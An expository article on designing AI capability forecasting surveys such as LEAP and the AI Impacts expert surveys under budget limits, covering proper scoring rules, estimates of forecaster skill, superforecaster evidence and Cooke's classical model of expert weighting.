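# Eliciting AI capability forecasts from experts under a fixed survey budget

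## AI forecasting surveys and what their budgets buy

An AI forecasting survey collects predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. The organiser puts questions to many people, usually AI researchers and sometimes economists, practised forecasters or the general public, and combines their answers into one forecast per question, often by taking the median. Respondents may include domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists expert surveys on AI going back to 2009.

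Answers are expensive, so a surveyor can afford only a limited number and has to decide whom to ask about what. Deciding well requires knowing each respondent's reliability, meaning how close that person's answers to a given kind of question tend to come to the outcome. For AI capabilities that are years away, the outcomes are not yet known.

### What a forecast looks like

The simplest kind of question has a yes-or-no outcome, and the forecast is a probability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, includes questions of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in detail. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are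 seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

A question like this needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for comparing the forecast with what happened. This one resolves to yes if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution by an AI, or by humans who testify to substantial AI help. "Substantial" means that most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solvers could probably not have produced the solution without AI. With no credible report, the question resolves to no. The resolution can therefore differ from what happened, at least for a while. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records that an AI-generated solution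 to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Clay list, was announced in September 2026. Under LEAP's criteria, the announcement alone does not resolve the question, because the resolution depends on the Clay Institute's report.

When the outcome is a number, a single best guess doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. LEAP therefore asks for quantile forecasts, usually the values that respondents think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. One question asked for the highest score any AI model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that take mathematicians hours or days. Respondents saw that the best score so far was 19%. Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, supplies the figure that resolves the question. If Epoch stops reporting, at least three outside experts help to settle the number. If a model has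 trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or disqualify its score.

Questions about dates come in two forms, and AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses both. In the "fixed-probabilities" form, a respondent gives the years by which an AI milestone (a stated level of capability) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which is a quantile forecast. In the "fixed-years" form, the respondent gives the probability that the milestone arrives within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years, which is three yes-or-no forecasts. In principle, both forms give points on the same probability curve, but Grace and colleagues got systematically later dates from the fixed-years form.

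A question that asks for a date also has to allow for the event never happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises LEAP's eighth wave, which asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year, assuming this happens. The median answers were 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, a respondent who gave exactly these answers puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and reaches 50% only some years later.

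Forecasts of a vote can also be misread. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is not the probability that progress will be rapid, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to treating it as one. The LEAP team changed its wording.

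Some survey questions cannot be resolved cleanly. AI Impacts asks when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The question is sensible, but if no laboratory tries the task, there is no outcome to check. LEAP's criteria are tighter, but its team still dropped a question on AI in school lessons after respondents interpreted it in opposing ways.

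### Scoring an answer

The usual measure of error on resolved yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose one respondent gave 0.81 to the Millennium Prize question and another gave 0.30. If the answer turns out to be yes, the first scores (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 and the second scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If the first respondent also gave 0.20 to another event that did not happen, that forecast scores 0.04, and the respondent's average over the two questions is 0.038. If the answer to the Millennium Prize question is no, the two respondents score 0.656 and 0.09 on it. Someone who says 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

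The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that respondents expect the best score when they report what they really believe. A little algebra shows why. If a respondent believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when r = p. A respondent who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 if they report it honestly and a worse one, 0.33, if they exaggerate to 0.9. Many natural-looking rules do not make honesty the best strategy. If the surveyor scored the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same respondent would expect 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and a better score, 0.40, from reporting 1.

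LEAP scores quantile forecasts with a rule that is also proper, so respondents minimise their expected loss by giving the values they actually hold. For the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit the forecast is above the outcome and 0.25 for each unit it is below. As another illustration, a respondent whose 25% value for FrontierMath was 60 would lose 7.5 points if the true score were 50 and 2.5 points if it were 70. The two penalties swap for the 75% quantile.

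A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the reward rises in proportion to the score. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few can tempt respondents to give extreme forecasts, which are more likely to finish first even when they score worse on average.

### Asking thousands of researchers once

AI Impacts runs the best-known series of large one-off surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It e-mails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working e-mail addresses, a response rate of 15%.

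The questionnaire in that survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model. Each respondent received four of them at random, so each task drew around 250 estimates. That produced roughly 10,000 answers. Asking every respondent about every task would have required about 108,000. Each answer consisted of three pairs of a probability and a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the curves without weighting respondents by their likely accuracy.

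Grace and colleagues had little basis for weighting the respondents. They caution that the respondents are experts in AI research and might lack general forecasting skill, and the payment for taking part did not depend on accuracy. Randomly splitting respondents among the questions spreads whatever skill they have evenly, but it gives up any gain from matching people to subjects they know.

The results of a one-off survey also go out of date. AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate), of which 1,580 remained after excluding people invited by mistake.

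### Asking the same panel every month

LEAP goes back to the same people roughly once a month, with five or six questions each time, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Its experts fall into four groups: computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, and policy researchers, mostly at think tanks. The team built a list of candidates for each (a sampling frame, in survey language) from sources such as highly cited authors, economics conferences on AI, contributors to leading models and research staff at policy institutes, and enlarged the lists when too few people signed up. The counts that Murphy and colleagues give for the enlarged frame yield these participation rates:

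| Expert group | People in frame | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Elsewhere the same paper reports 339 experts who completed at least one survey. The difference may come from people who joined through referrals and other side channels. Counting all 339 would still give a rate of only 8.4%.

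The survey also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The public sample has about 1,400 people, most of whom had stayed in demanding earlier studies, and the team reweights their answers to match the US population.

An expert who completes a full year of surveys receives a fixed fee of $2,000, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. Respondents can also win prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules. Because some questions are harder than others, the team puts scores on a common scale before comparing respondents. It also designed the prizes so that answering an extra question never lowers anyone's chance of winning. Well-argued written explanations can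 win separate prizes.

### What is scarce

Experts' time is the obvious constraint. Over the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of respondents in each group, so a rough bill for one wave is easy to draw up:

| Group | Respondents in Wave 2 | Median minutes | Person-hours | Fixed fees |
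|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 277 | 44 | 203 | $46,000 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 90 | 87 | $5,000 |
| Public | 1,022 | 29 | 494 | $8,000 |
| All | 1,357 | – | 784 | $59,000 |

The estimate of hours is probably too low, because it uses the median as if it were the average and the survey software stops its clock whenever a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up. The fees exclude prizes and staff. The order of magnitude is still useful. Experts spent about 200 hours answering five forecasting questions, several of them with more than one date, and one open-ended question. One expert's answer to one question costs around $30 and takes seven or eight minutes.

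More money would not fix every problem with these surveys, because many people do not reply, and those who do differ from those who don't. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for both differences and found that their headline results barely moved, which is reassuring about the traits they could measure. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar concern that expert surveys in general may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

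The shortage of lab staff is more troubling for capability questions because they see new models first. AI Impacts has the same shortage for a different reason. It builds its lists from publications, and the leading companies now publish less. Lab staff who do join a panel cannot always help. Several LEAP members, for example, skip questions about which they have inside information.

Tournament organisers can also use outcomes to identify good forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise designers with sufficient resources to start with thousands of forecasters, pose a large batch of questions and score the results. This works when questions resolve within months, but none of the forecasting questions in LEAP's second wave had a deadline before the end of 2027, and some run to 2040. LEAP also includes questions with earlier dates, and evidence on some of these arrives quickly. In May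 2026, before the eighth wave had closed, a new model came close to the median expert's end-of-year forecast on one benchmark. But a question that resolves quickly is, almost by definition, about a small step from the present.

### The allocation problem

A survey has Q questions, N respondents and a budget of B answers. The variable a(i,q) is 1 if respondent i receives question q, and 0 if not. Choosing these values is called routing, and their sum cannot exceed B. Each respondent also has a personal limit, perhaps six questions a month. If some people's answers cost more than others', the surveyor caps total spending instead of the number of answers.

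Let x(i,q) be the answer that respondent i gives and y(q) the outcome. The surveyor combines the answers to each question into a forecast f(q), for instance a weighted average in which the weights add up to 1. The aim is to choose the routing and the weights so as to make

the sum over all questions of E[(f(q) − y(q))²]

as small as possible, where E stands for the expected value. For yes-or-no questions each term is the expected Brier score of the combined forecast. For dates or benchmark scores the surveyor must first put the errors on a common scale, or a question measured in years would swamp one measured in probabilities. A surveyor who cares more about some questions can give their terms more weight.

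A respondent's reliability can vary by topic. Let s(i,t) be the expected squared error of respondent i on a question about topic t, so that a low value means high reliability. Suppose there are two respondents, one question on mathematics and one on robotics, and money for one answer from each respondent. Respondent A has an expected squared error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on robotics; respondent B has 0.20 and 0.15. Sending mathematics to A and robotics to B gives a total expected error of 0.25. The opposite assignment gives 0.45, and choosing between the two assignments by coin toss gives 0.35 on average. Good estimates of reliability therefore reduce the total expected error by 0.10 compared with the coin toss, and estimates that get the two respondents the wrong way round increase it by the same amount.

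Before sending out any questions, the surveyor knows Q, N and B, what each answer costs, the wording and deadline of every question, each respondent's profession, and all earlier answers and any outcomes so far. The surveyor has to estimate everything else. Past waves give a fair idea of who will reply. LEAP's expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The values of s(i,t) are much harder to estimate, as is the shared error, which is the part of the error that respondents have in common and that averaging their answers does not remove. Collecting answers to measure reliability also uses up part of B.

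The institute sorts LEAP's questions into five categories: inputs to AI development, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios. Measuring the reliability of each of the 339 experts separately in each category would mean estimating 1,695 unknowns. The second wave collected at most 1,385 expert answers to forecasting questions, counting an answer that covers several dates once. That is less than one answer per unknown, with the first deadline more than two years away.

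## Estimating skill from forecasts that have resolved

Most questions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments resolve within months, so these tournaments do not have LEAP's shortage of outcomes. An active forecaster can accumulate a hundred or more resolved forecasts. Much of what researchers know about measuring forecasting skill therefore comes from two programmes sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The first ran from 2011 to 2015. After two years, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding every university team except the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania. The second programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, held seasons in 2018 and 2019.

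### Why a raw average misleads

The obvious measure of skill, a respondent's average Brier score, works well if everyone forecasts the same questions on the same day, which rarely happens. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues point out in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* that a weather forecaster who predicts next week's rain will look worse than one who predicts tomorrow's, and that forecasters in Seattle and Phoenix are hard to compare.

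Participants in the Good Judgment Project chose their own questions. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) report in *An IRT forecasting model* that almost two thirds of the possible answers were missing, across more than 4,300 forecasters and 300 questions over three years. They argue that the gaps are not random, because people prefer questions that look easy or fall within their own field. Raw average scores can therefore rank forecasters wrongly. In an invented example where lower scores are better, one respondent answers only easy questions and scores 0.07, while the average forecaster scores 0.05 on them. Another answers only hard questions and scores 0.20, while the average forecaster scores 0.24. The first respondent has a much better raw average, even though only the second outperformed the average forecaster on the questions they answered.

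Scoring people only on the questions that all of them answered would be fair, but it would discard data. The more respondents there are, the fewer questions all of them will have answered.

### Adjusting for the question

A simple correction is to compare each score with other people's scores on the same question. The surveyor subtracts the question's average score from the respondent's score, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and averages the results over all the questions the respondent answered. This ranks the two respondents in the illustration correctly.

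Standardised scores still ignore timing. Someone who answers the day before the deadline has an easier task than someone who answered two months earlier. They also depend on who else took part: if only strong forecasters attempt a question, an ordinary score on it looks bad. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, dealt with both problems by fitting one equation to all the forecasts at once:

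accuracy = forecaster's skill + question's easiness + effect of time remaining + error.

Because the equation also yields an estimate of every rival's skill, a respondent loses little by answering a question that attracted strong rivals.

Item response theory, which comes from school testing, adds the idea that some questions reveal more about skill than others. In its standard form, the chance that respondent i gets question q right is

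1 / (1 + exp(−a(q) × (θ(i) − b(q)))),

where θ(i) is the respondent's skill, b(q) the question's difficulty and a(q) its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong respondents from weak ones. As an illustration, take two respondents with skills of 0 and 1 and a question of difficulty 0. If the discrimination is 3, their chances of being right are 50% and 95%. If it is 0.2, the chances are 50% and 55%, and the answers say almost nothing about who is better. Software estimates all the skills, difficulties and discriminations together from the full table of answers. Two people who have no questions in common can still end up on the same scale, because other respondents link them.

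Forecasts are probabilities, so they are not simply right or wrong. Merkle and colleagues took the probability that a respondent gave to the actual outcome and transformed it to an unbounded scale. They modelled the result as the sum of the question's easiness, which changes as the deadline approaches, the question's discrimination times the respondent's skill, and noise. Bo and colleagues instead rounded every forecast to one of six values from 0 to 1 and modelled the probability of each resulting Brier score. Their skill estimate amounts to a sum of Brier scores that gives more weight to more discriminating questions.

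Merkle and colleagues compared their item response model with simple averages of scores, using data from 241 very active forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. They limited the data for a small group to ten forecasts per member, estimated those members' skill, and then estimated it again from 66 new forecasts. Over twenty repetitions, the average correlation between the two estimates was 0.48 for raw Brier scores, 0.59 for standardised scores and 0.73 for the item response model.

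That comparison favours the item response model, because each method had to predict only its own later estimate. Under this model, a bold forecast raises the skill estimate a lot if it turns out right but lowers it only a little if it turns out wrong. People who habitually make bold forecasts could therefore get stable estimates without being accurate by a proper scoring rule. Bo and colleagues ran a harder test, using the first three years of records to predict 130 forecasters' average Brier scores in the fourth year. The plain average of past Brier scores explained 37% of the variation, almost as much as their own model (39%) and far more than the model of Merkle and colleagues (7%).

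The evidence is mixed on how well skill can be estimated when forecasters skip many questions. In simulations by Bo and colleagues, estimated skill still correlated at 0.88 with true skill when 80% of the answers were missing, and at 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more. But the simulated answers came from the model itself, so this did not test whether the model fits real people. On real data with many gaps, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of only 0.30 between item response estimates and average standardised scores. They consider the average scores, which are simpler, more practical when people answer a small share of the questions.

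On a panel like LEAP, where members answer the same few questions within the same weeks, standardised scores should be enough to estimate skill. If the surveyor starts sending different questions to different people, adjusting for question difficulty matters again. Many AI questions also ask for quantile forecasts, which *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* discusses as an extension.

### How much of a lead lasts

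Even a perfectly adjusted average contains luck. Someone who rightly gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Luck of this kind averages out as questions accumulate, while lasting differences in skill remain. To estimate a respondent's lasting lead over the average, the surveyor multiplies the observed lead by the shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = (variance of lasting skill) / (variance of lasting skill + per-question noise variance / n),

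where n is the number of resolved questions that the respondent has answered.

As an example with invented inputs, suppose lasting skill has a standard deviation of 0.03 Brier points across respondents, and the noise on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of skill is 0.03² = 0.0009. After 25 questions, the noise in the average has a variance of 0.15²/25, which is also 0.0009, so skill makes up half the total variance and the factor is 0.5. A respondent who is 0.06 ahead of the average after 25 questions therefore has an expected lasting lead of 0.03. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, this respondent has about a 92% chance of being better than average, but their lasting lead could easily be 0.01 or 0.05. After 100 questions, the noise variance falls to 0.000225 and the factor rises to 0.8.

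The same arithmetic explains why top scorers tend to do worse on later questions. They reached the top through both skill and good luck, and only the skill carries over. With the same invented inputs, the best 2% of a large group would lead the average by about 0.10 after 25 questions, but by only about 0.05 on new ones. If the surveyor waited for 100 questions before choosing, the top 2% would have a smaller lead, about 0.08, but would keep 0.065 of it on new questions.

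The Good Judgment Project's public rankings included a rough form of shrinkage. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that when a forecaster skipped a question, the organisers filled in the median score of that forecaster's peers. Someone who beat the median by 0.06 on 25 questions out of 100 would therefore get an overall lead of 0.015. This shrinks the lead more than the formula, which gives 0.03, but it stops people from ranking first after a few lucky answers.

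A surveyor can also measure the shrinkage factor. If the same people answer two separate sets of n questions, the expected correlation between their average scores on the two sets equals the factor for n questions. In the second season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, forecasters answered 55 questions on average, or about 27 in each half of the season, and the correlation between the halves was 0.54 for simple standardised scores. This implies that the noise variance for one question was about 23 times the variance of lasting skill, close to the ratio of 25 in the illustrative case.

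The formula holds only if luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. AI questions may not meet this condition, because many of them depend on the overall speed of progress. A respondent who expects fast progress will beat the crowd on twenty benchmark questions at once if progress happens to be fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise on any two questions has a correlation of just 0.1. The factor after 25 questions then drops from 0.5 to 0.23, and 100 questions raise it only to 0.27. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps in this case, so the surveyor needs questions whose outcomes depend on different things.

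### What past accuracy predicts

Himmelstein and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how a forecasting record becomes more useful over time. They used both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which IARPA set the questions and participants were randomly assigned to research teams. The first season's participants were unpaid volunteers, and the analysis covers those who made at least five forecasts. In the second season, the team paid people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Before forecasting, everyone took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and filled in questionnaires about their thinking style.

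| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average number of questions answered | 14 | 55 |
| *Correlation of skill estimates between the two halves of the season* | | |
| Standardised scores | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Scores adjusted for question and time | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Item response model | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| *Correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on later questions* | | |
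| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Standardised scores only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Item response model only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Item response model and traits | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Past accuracy moderately predicts later accuracy. The correlations were higher in the second season, when people answered about four times as many questions.

To find out how many resolved questions are needed to estimate skill, Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the questions by resolution date and estimated each forecaster's skill after the first 10 resolutions, the first 20 and so on. Each time, they used these estimates, along with traits, demographic data and activity, to predict accuracy on a fixed set of later questions. Past accuracy and activity together became more predictive than traits after only 20 questions had resolved. In the first season, though, the number of forecasts a person had made was more informative than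 their accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. After 80 resolutions, predictions using the item response model explained 57% of the lasting differences between forecasters, compared with 34% for predictions using simple standardised scores.

The "20 questions" figure counts resolved questions, not answers per person. By the time 80 questions had resolved, forecasters had made an average of 203 forecasts each in the first season, counting revisions, but only 34 in the second. This is probably why the second-season predictions explained only 35% of the differences at that point and needed 200 resolutions to reach 53%. The second season is the better guide for a survey that asks each question once.

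Traits are useful mainly before a forecaster has a record. Together with age, gender and education, they explained 14% of the lasting differences between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Reasoning ability was the most consistent predictor. Its correlation with accuracy was about 0.2 among the volunteers, and two short tests of number patterns and numeracy had correlations of 0.23 to 0.30 among the paid forecasters. Political knowledge helped a little, with correlations around 0.1, and overconfidence about that knowledge predicted poor forecasting slightly more strongly. A questionnaire on open-mindedness predicted accuracy in the first season but not in the second, when its items barely correlated with one another. Education also predicted accuracy only in the first season, perhaps because only 11% of the paid forecasters had a degree.

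Once forecasters had a track record, adding traits to the item response estimate did not improve the predictions (see the last rows of the table). The first season's trait tests took 51 minutes on average, longer than the median expert spends on a whole LEAP survey, though the team later cut them from 106 items to 36 without losing much. The next section covers other tests of skill that need no track record.

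Himmelstein and colleagues also tested whether weighting forecasters by predicted skill improves a combined forecast. They used IARPA's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 and gives 0.5 for always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question. In the first season, the equally weighted crowd scored 0.271. Weighting by traits alone lowered this to 0.239, and the best combination of traits and past accuracy lowered it to 0.236. In the second season the improvement was smaller, from 0.339 to 0.323, and the best weights came from simple standardised scores. Once the weights reflected a reasonable estimate of skill, refining that estimate added little.

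Even "lasting" skill persists for only a limited time. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 Good Judgment Project members who worked alone into two halves. The correlation between standardised scores on the halves was 0.74. Forecasters' rankings in the project had a correlation of only about 0.4 from one season to the next. Random halves cover the same months, so both reflect temporary influences on a person's performance, such as enthusiasm or a run of questions on a familiar region. The two figures use different measures and are not strictly comparable, but the lower one is the better guide to how someone will do next year.

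### The superforecasters

The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which put each season's new superforecasters, its top 2%, to work together in elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that their accuracy did not regress toward the mean in either of two successive years, over hundreds of questions on many topics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if results were pure luck.

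In the data of Bo and colleagues, 91 superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.38 for 150 other very active forecasters, on the scale where always answering 50% earns 0.5. Part of this gap is luck, since the data include seasons in which people earned the superforecaster label through their scores. Scores from later years are better evidence of skill because they exclude the lucky scores that contributed to the original selection.

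Yet if rankings in successive seasons have a correlation of only about 0.4, top scorers should on average lose more than half of their lead. The superforecasters as a group lost none, which suggests that something made them better after their selection. The elite teams are the obvious candidate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that these teams beat all the other groups in the tournament and that their members were more likely to share news and ask each other questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by project leaders Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, attributes the project's success to five causes: finding talented people, training them in probability, putting forecasters in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and better methods of combining forecasts. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered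 and partly created".

The cleanest way to separate the discovery of skilled forecasters from the effect of teams would be to have a randomly chosen half of the top scorers work alone. Without such an experiment, the best evidence for discovery comes from the 515 forecasters who had no teammates. They differed consistently in accuracy, so teams cannot account for all of the skill differences. But teams may well explain why the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back toward the average. A surveyor who recruits superforecasters and has them answer alone should therefore expect some of their historical advantage to disappear.

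Effort is another part of the explanation. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists time spent deliberating and frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy in the tournament, along with reasoning ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests that picking the best performers from the public partly selects for people who try harder. LEAP's figures are consistent with this, since its median superforecaster spends about twice as long on a survey as its median expert. Diligence is as useful to a surveyor as talent if it carries over to the new task, but it may not always carry over. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* also reports that in a later tournament, CSET Foretell, another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecasters" team's.

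Good Judgment Project scores partly reflect how often forecasters updated, which is a problem for surveys that ask only once. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster replaced it, and the score for a question was the average over those days. Suppose two people give 60% to an event on the first day of a 100-day question, and the event happens on the last day. One never updates and scores 0.16. The other follows the news, moves to 95% halfway through and scores about 0.08. A survey on the first day would have received the same answer from both.

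Atanasov and Himmelstein studied updating among the 515 solo forecasters. Frequent updating was an extremely stable habit, and forecasters who updated more often had lower errors on other questions, with a correlation of −0.32. But forecasters also differed consistently in the quality of their first forecasts. Their scores on random halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.68 when only first forecasts counted, compared with 0.83 for last forecasts. The first-forecast score is the relevant one for a survey without updates, and a surveyor with access to tournament data can calculate it.

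The original selection took several years, so few surveyors could repeat it. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) notes that smaller studies may have to use a less selective cutoff. For example, the top 2% of LEAP's 339 experts would be seven people.

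## Testing experts before their forecasts resolve

Atanasov and Himmelstein note that tournament seasons in the Good Judgment Project lasted about nine months and covered more than 100 questions. A surveyor who cannot wait that long can spend part of the budget on testing the experts instead. Some tests consist of questions about quantities in the experts' own field, and others measure general reasoning and forecasting ability.

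### Cooke's classical model

The best-known test of field knowledge is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists uses including nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the surveyor knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Experts answer each one with a quantile forecast, normally giving 5%, 50% and 95% values. The surveyor then calculates two scores, which *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains in detail.

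The calibration score measures whether the expert's stated chances match what happened. The three values divide the possible outcomes into four intervals, with probabilities p(k) of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The surveyor counts the share s(k) of the M outcomes that fell into each interval and calculates

r = 2M × the sum over the four intervals of s(k) × ln(s(k)/p(k)).

If the shares match the probabilities exactly, r is zero, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large by chance. The usual approximation uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions an exact match is impossible, and the highest achievable score is 0.83.

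Calibration alone would reward vagueness. An expert whose ranges are so wide that all ten outcomes fall inside them, five on each side of the median, still scores 0.55. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

the sum over the four intervals of p(k) × ln(p(k)/w(k)),

where w(k) is the share of the plausible range that interval k covers. For a benchmark score the plausible range is 0 to 100%. For an unbounded quantity it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, or to the true value if that lies further out, plus 10% at each end. An answer that spreads its probability evenly over the range scores zero. The surveyor averages the score over all questions.

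An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The table shows an invented example with ten seed questions about benchmark scores and a cutoff of 0.05. The information scores are calculated on the assumption that the typical answer is representative.

| Respondent | Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95% values) | Outcomes in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
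|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Respondent C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten outcomes fell outside them. Even without the cutoff, C's weight would be only about 0.3%, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. B has a lower calibration score than A, but B's narrower ranges make up for it. The lower score is weak evidence that B is less well calibrated, because if just two more outcomes had landed above B's median instead of below it, B would also have scored 0.83 and received 68% of the weight. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between experts whose calibration scores are all well above 0.05.

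The software usually chooses the cutoff instead of fixing it at 0.05. It tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, scores the resulting combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the cutoff with the best result. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, recalls that the theory required a positive cutoff but did not specify its value, and that the statistician Simon French suggested this way of choosing it. Some practitioners set the cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight.

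The surveyor then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can produce a range that the experts themselves consider very unlikely. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, so averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

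### Performance weights against equal weights

Experts' scores on these tests vary widely, and most are poor. In 49 professional studies from 2006 onwards, only 133 of 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, although most panels included at least one who did. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences by shuffling each panel's answers to every question among its members 1,000 times. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such cases.

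That is good evidence that experts differ, but Cooke and colleagues are wrong to treat it as a refutation of equal weighting. Even if experts differ, ten questions may be too few to tell who is better, and weights based on noise can do worse than equal weights. A more direct test is whether the weights improve forecasts on questions that weren't used to set them.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran this test on 33 of the studies. On the questions that set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. They also calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). On these held-out questions, performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information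 in 26 of the 33 studies. It also beat equal weighting in 42 of the later set of 49 studies.

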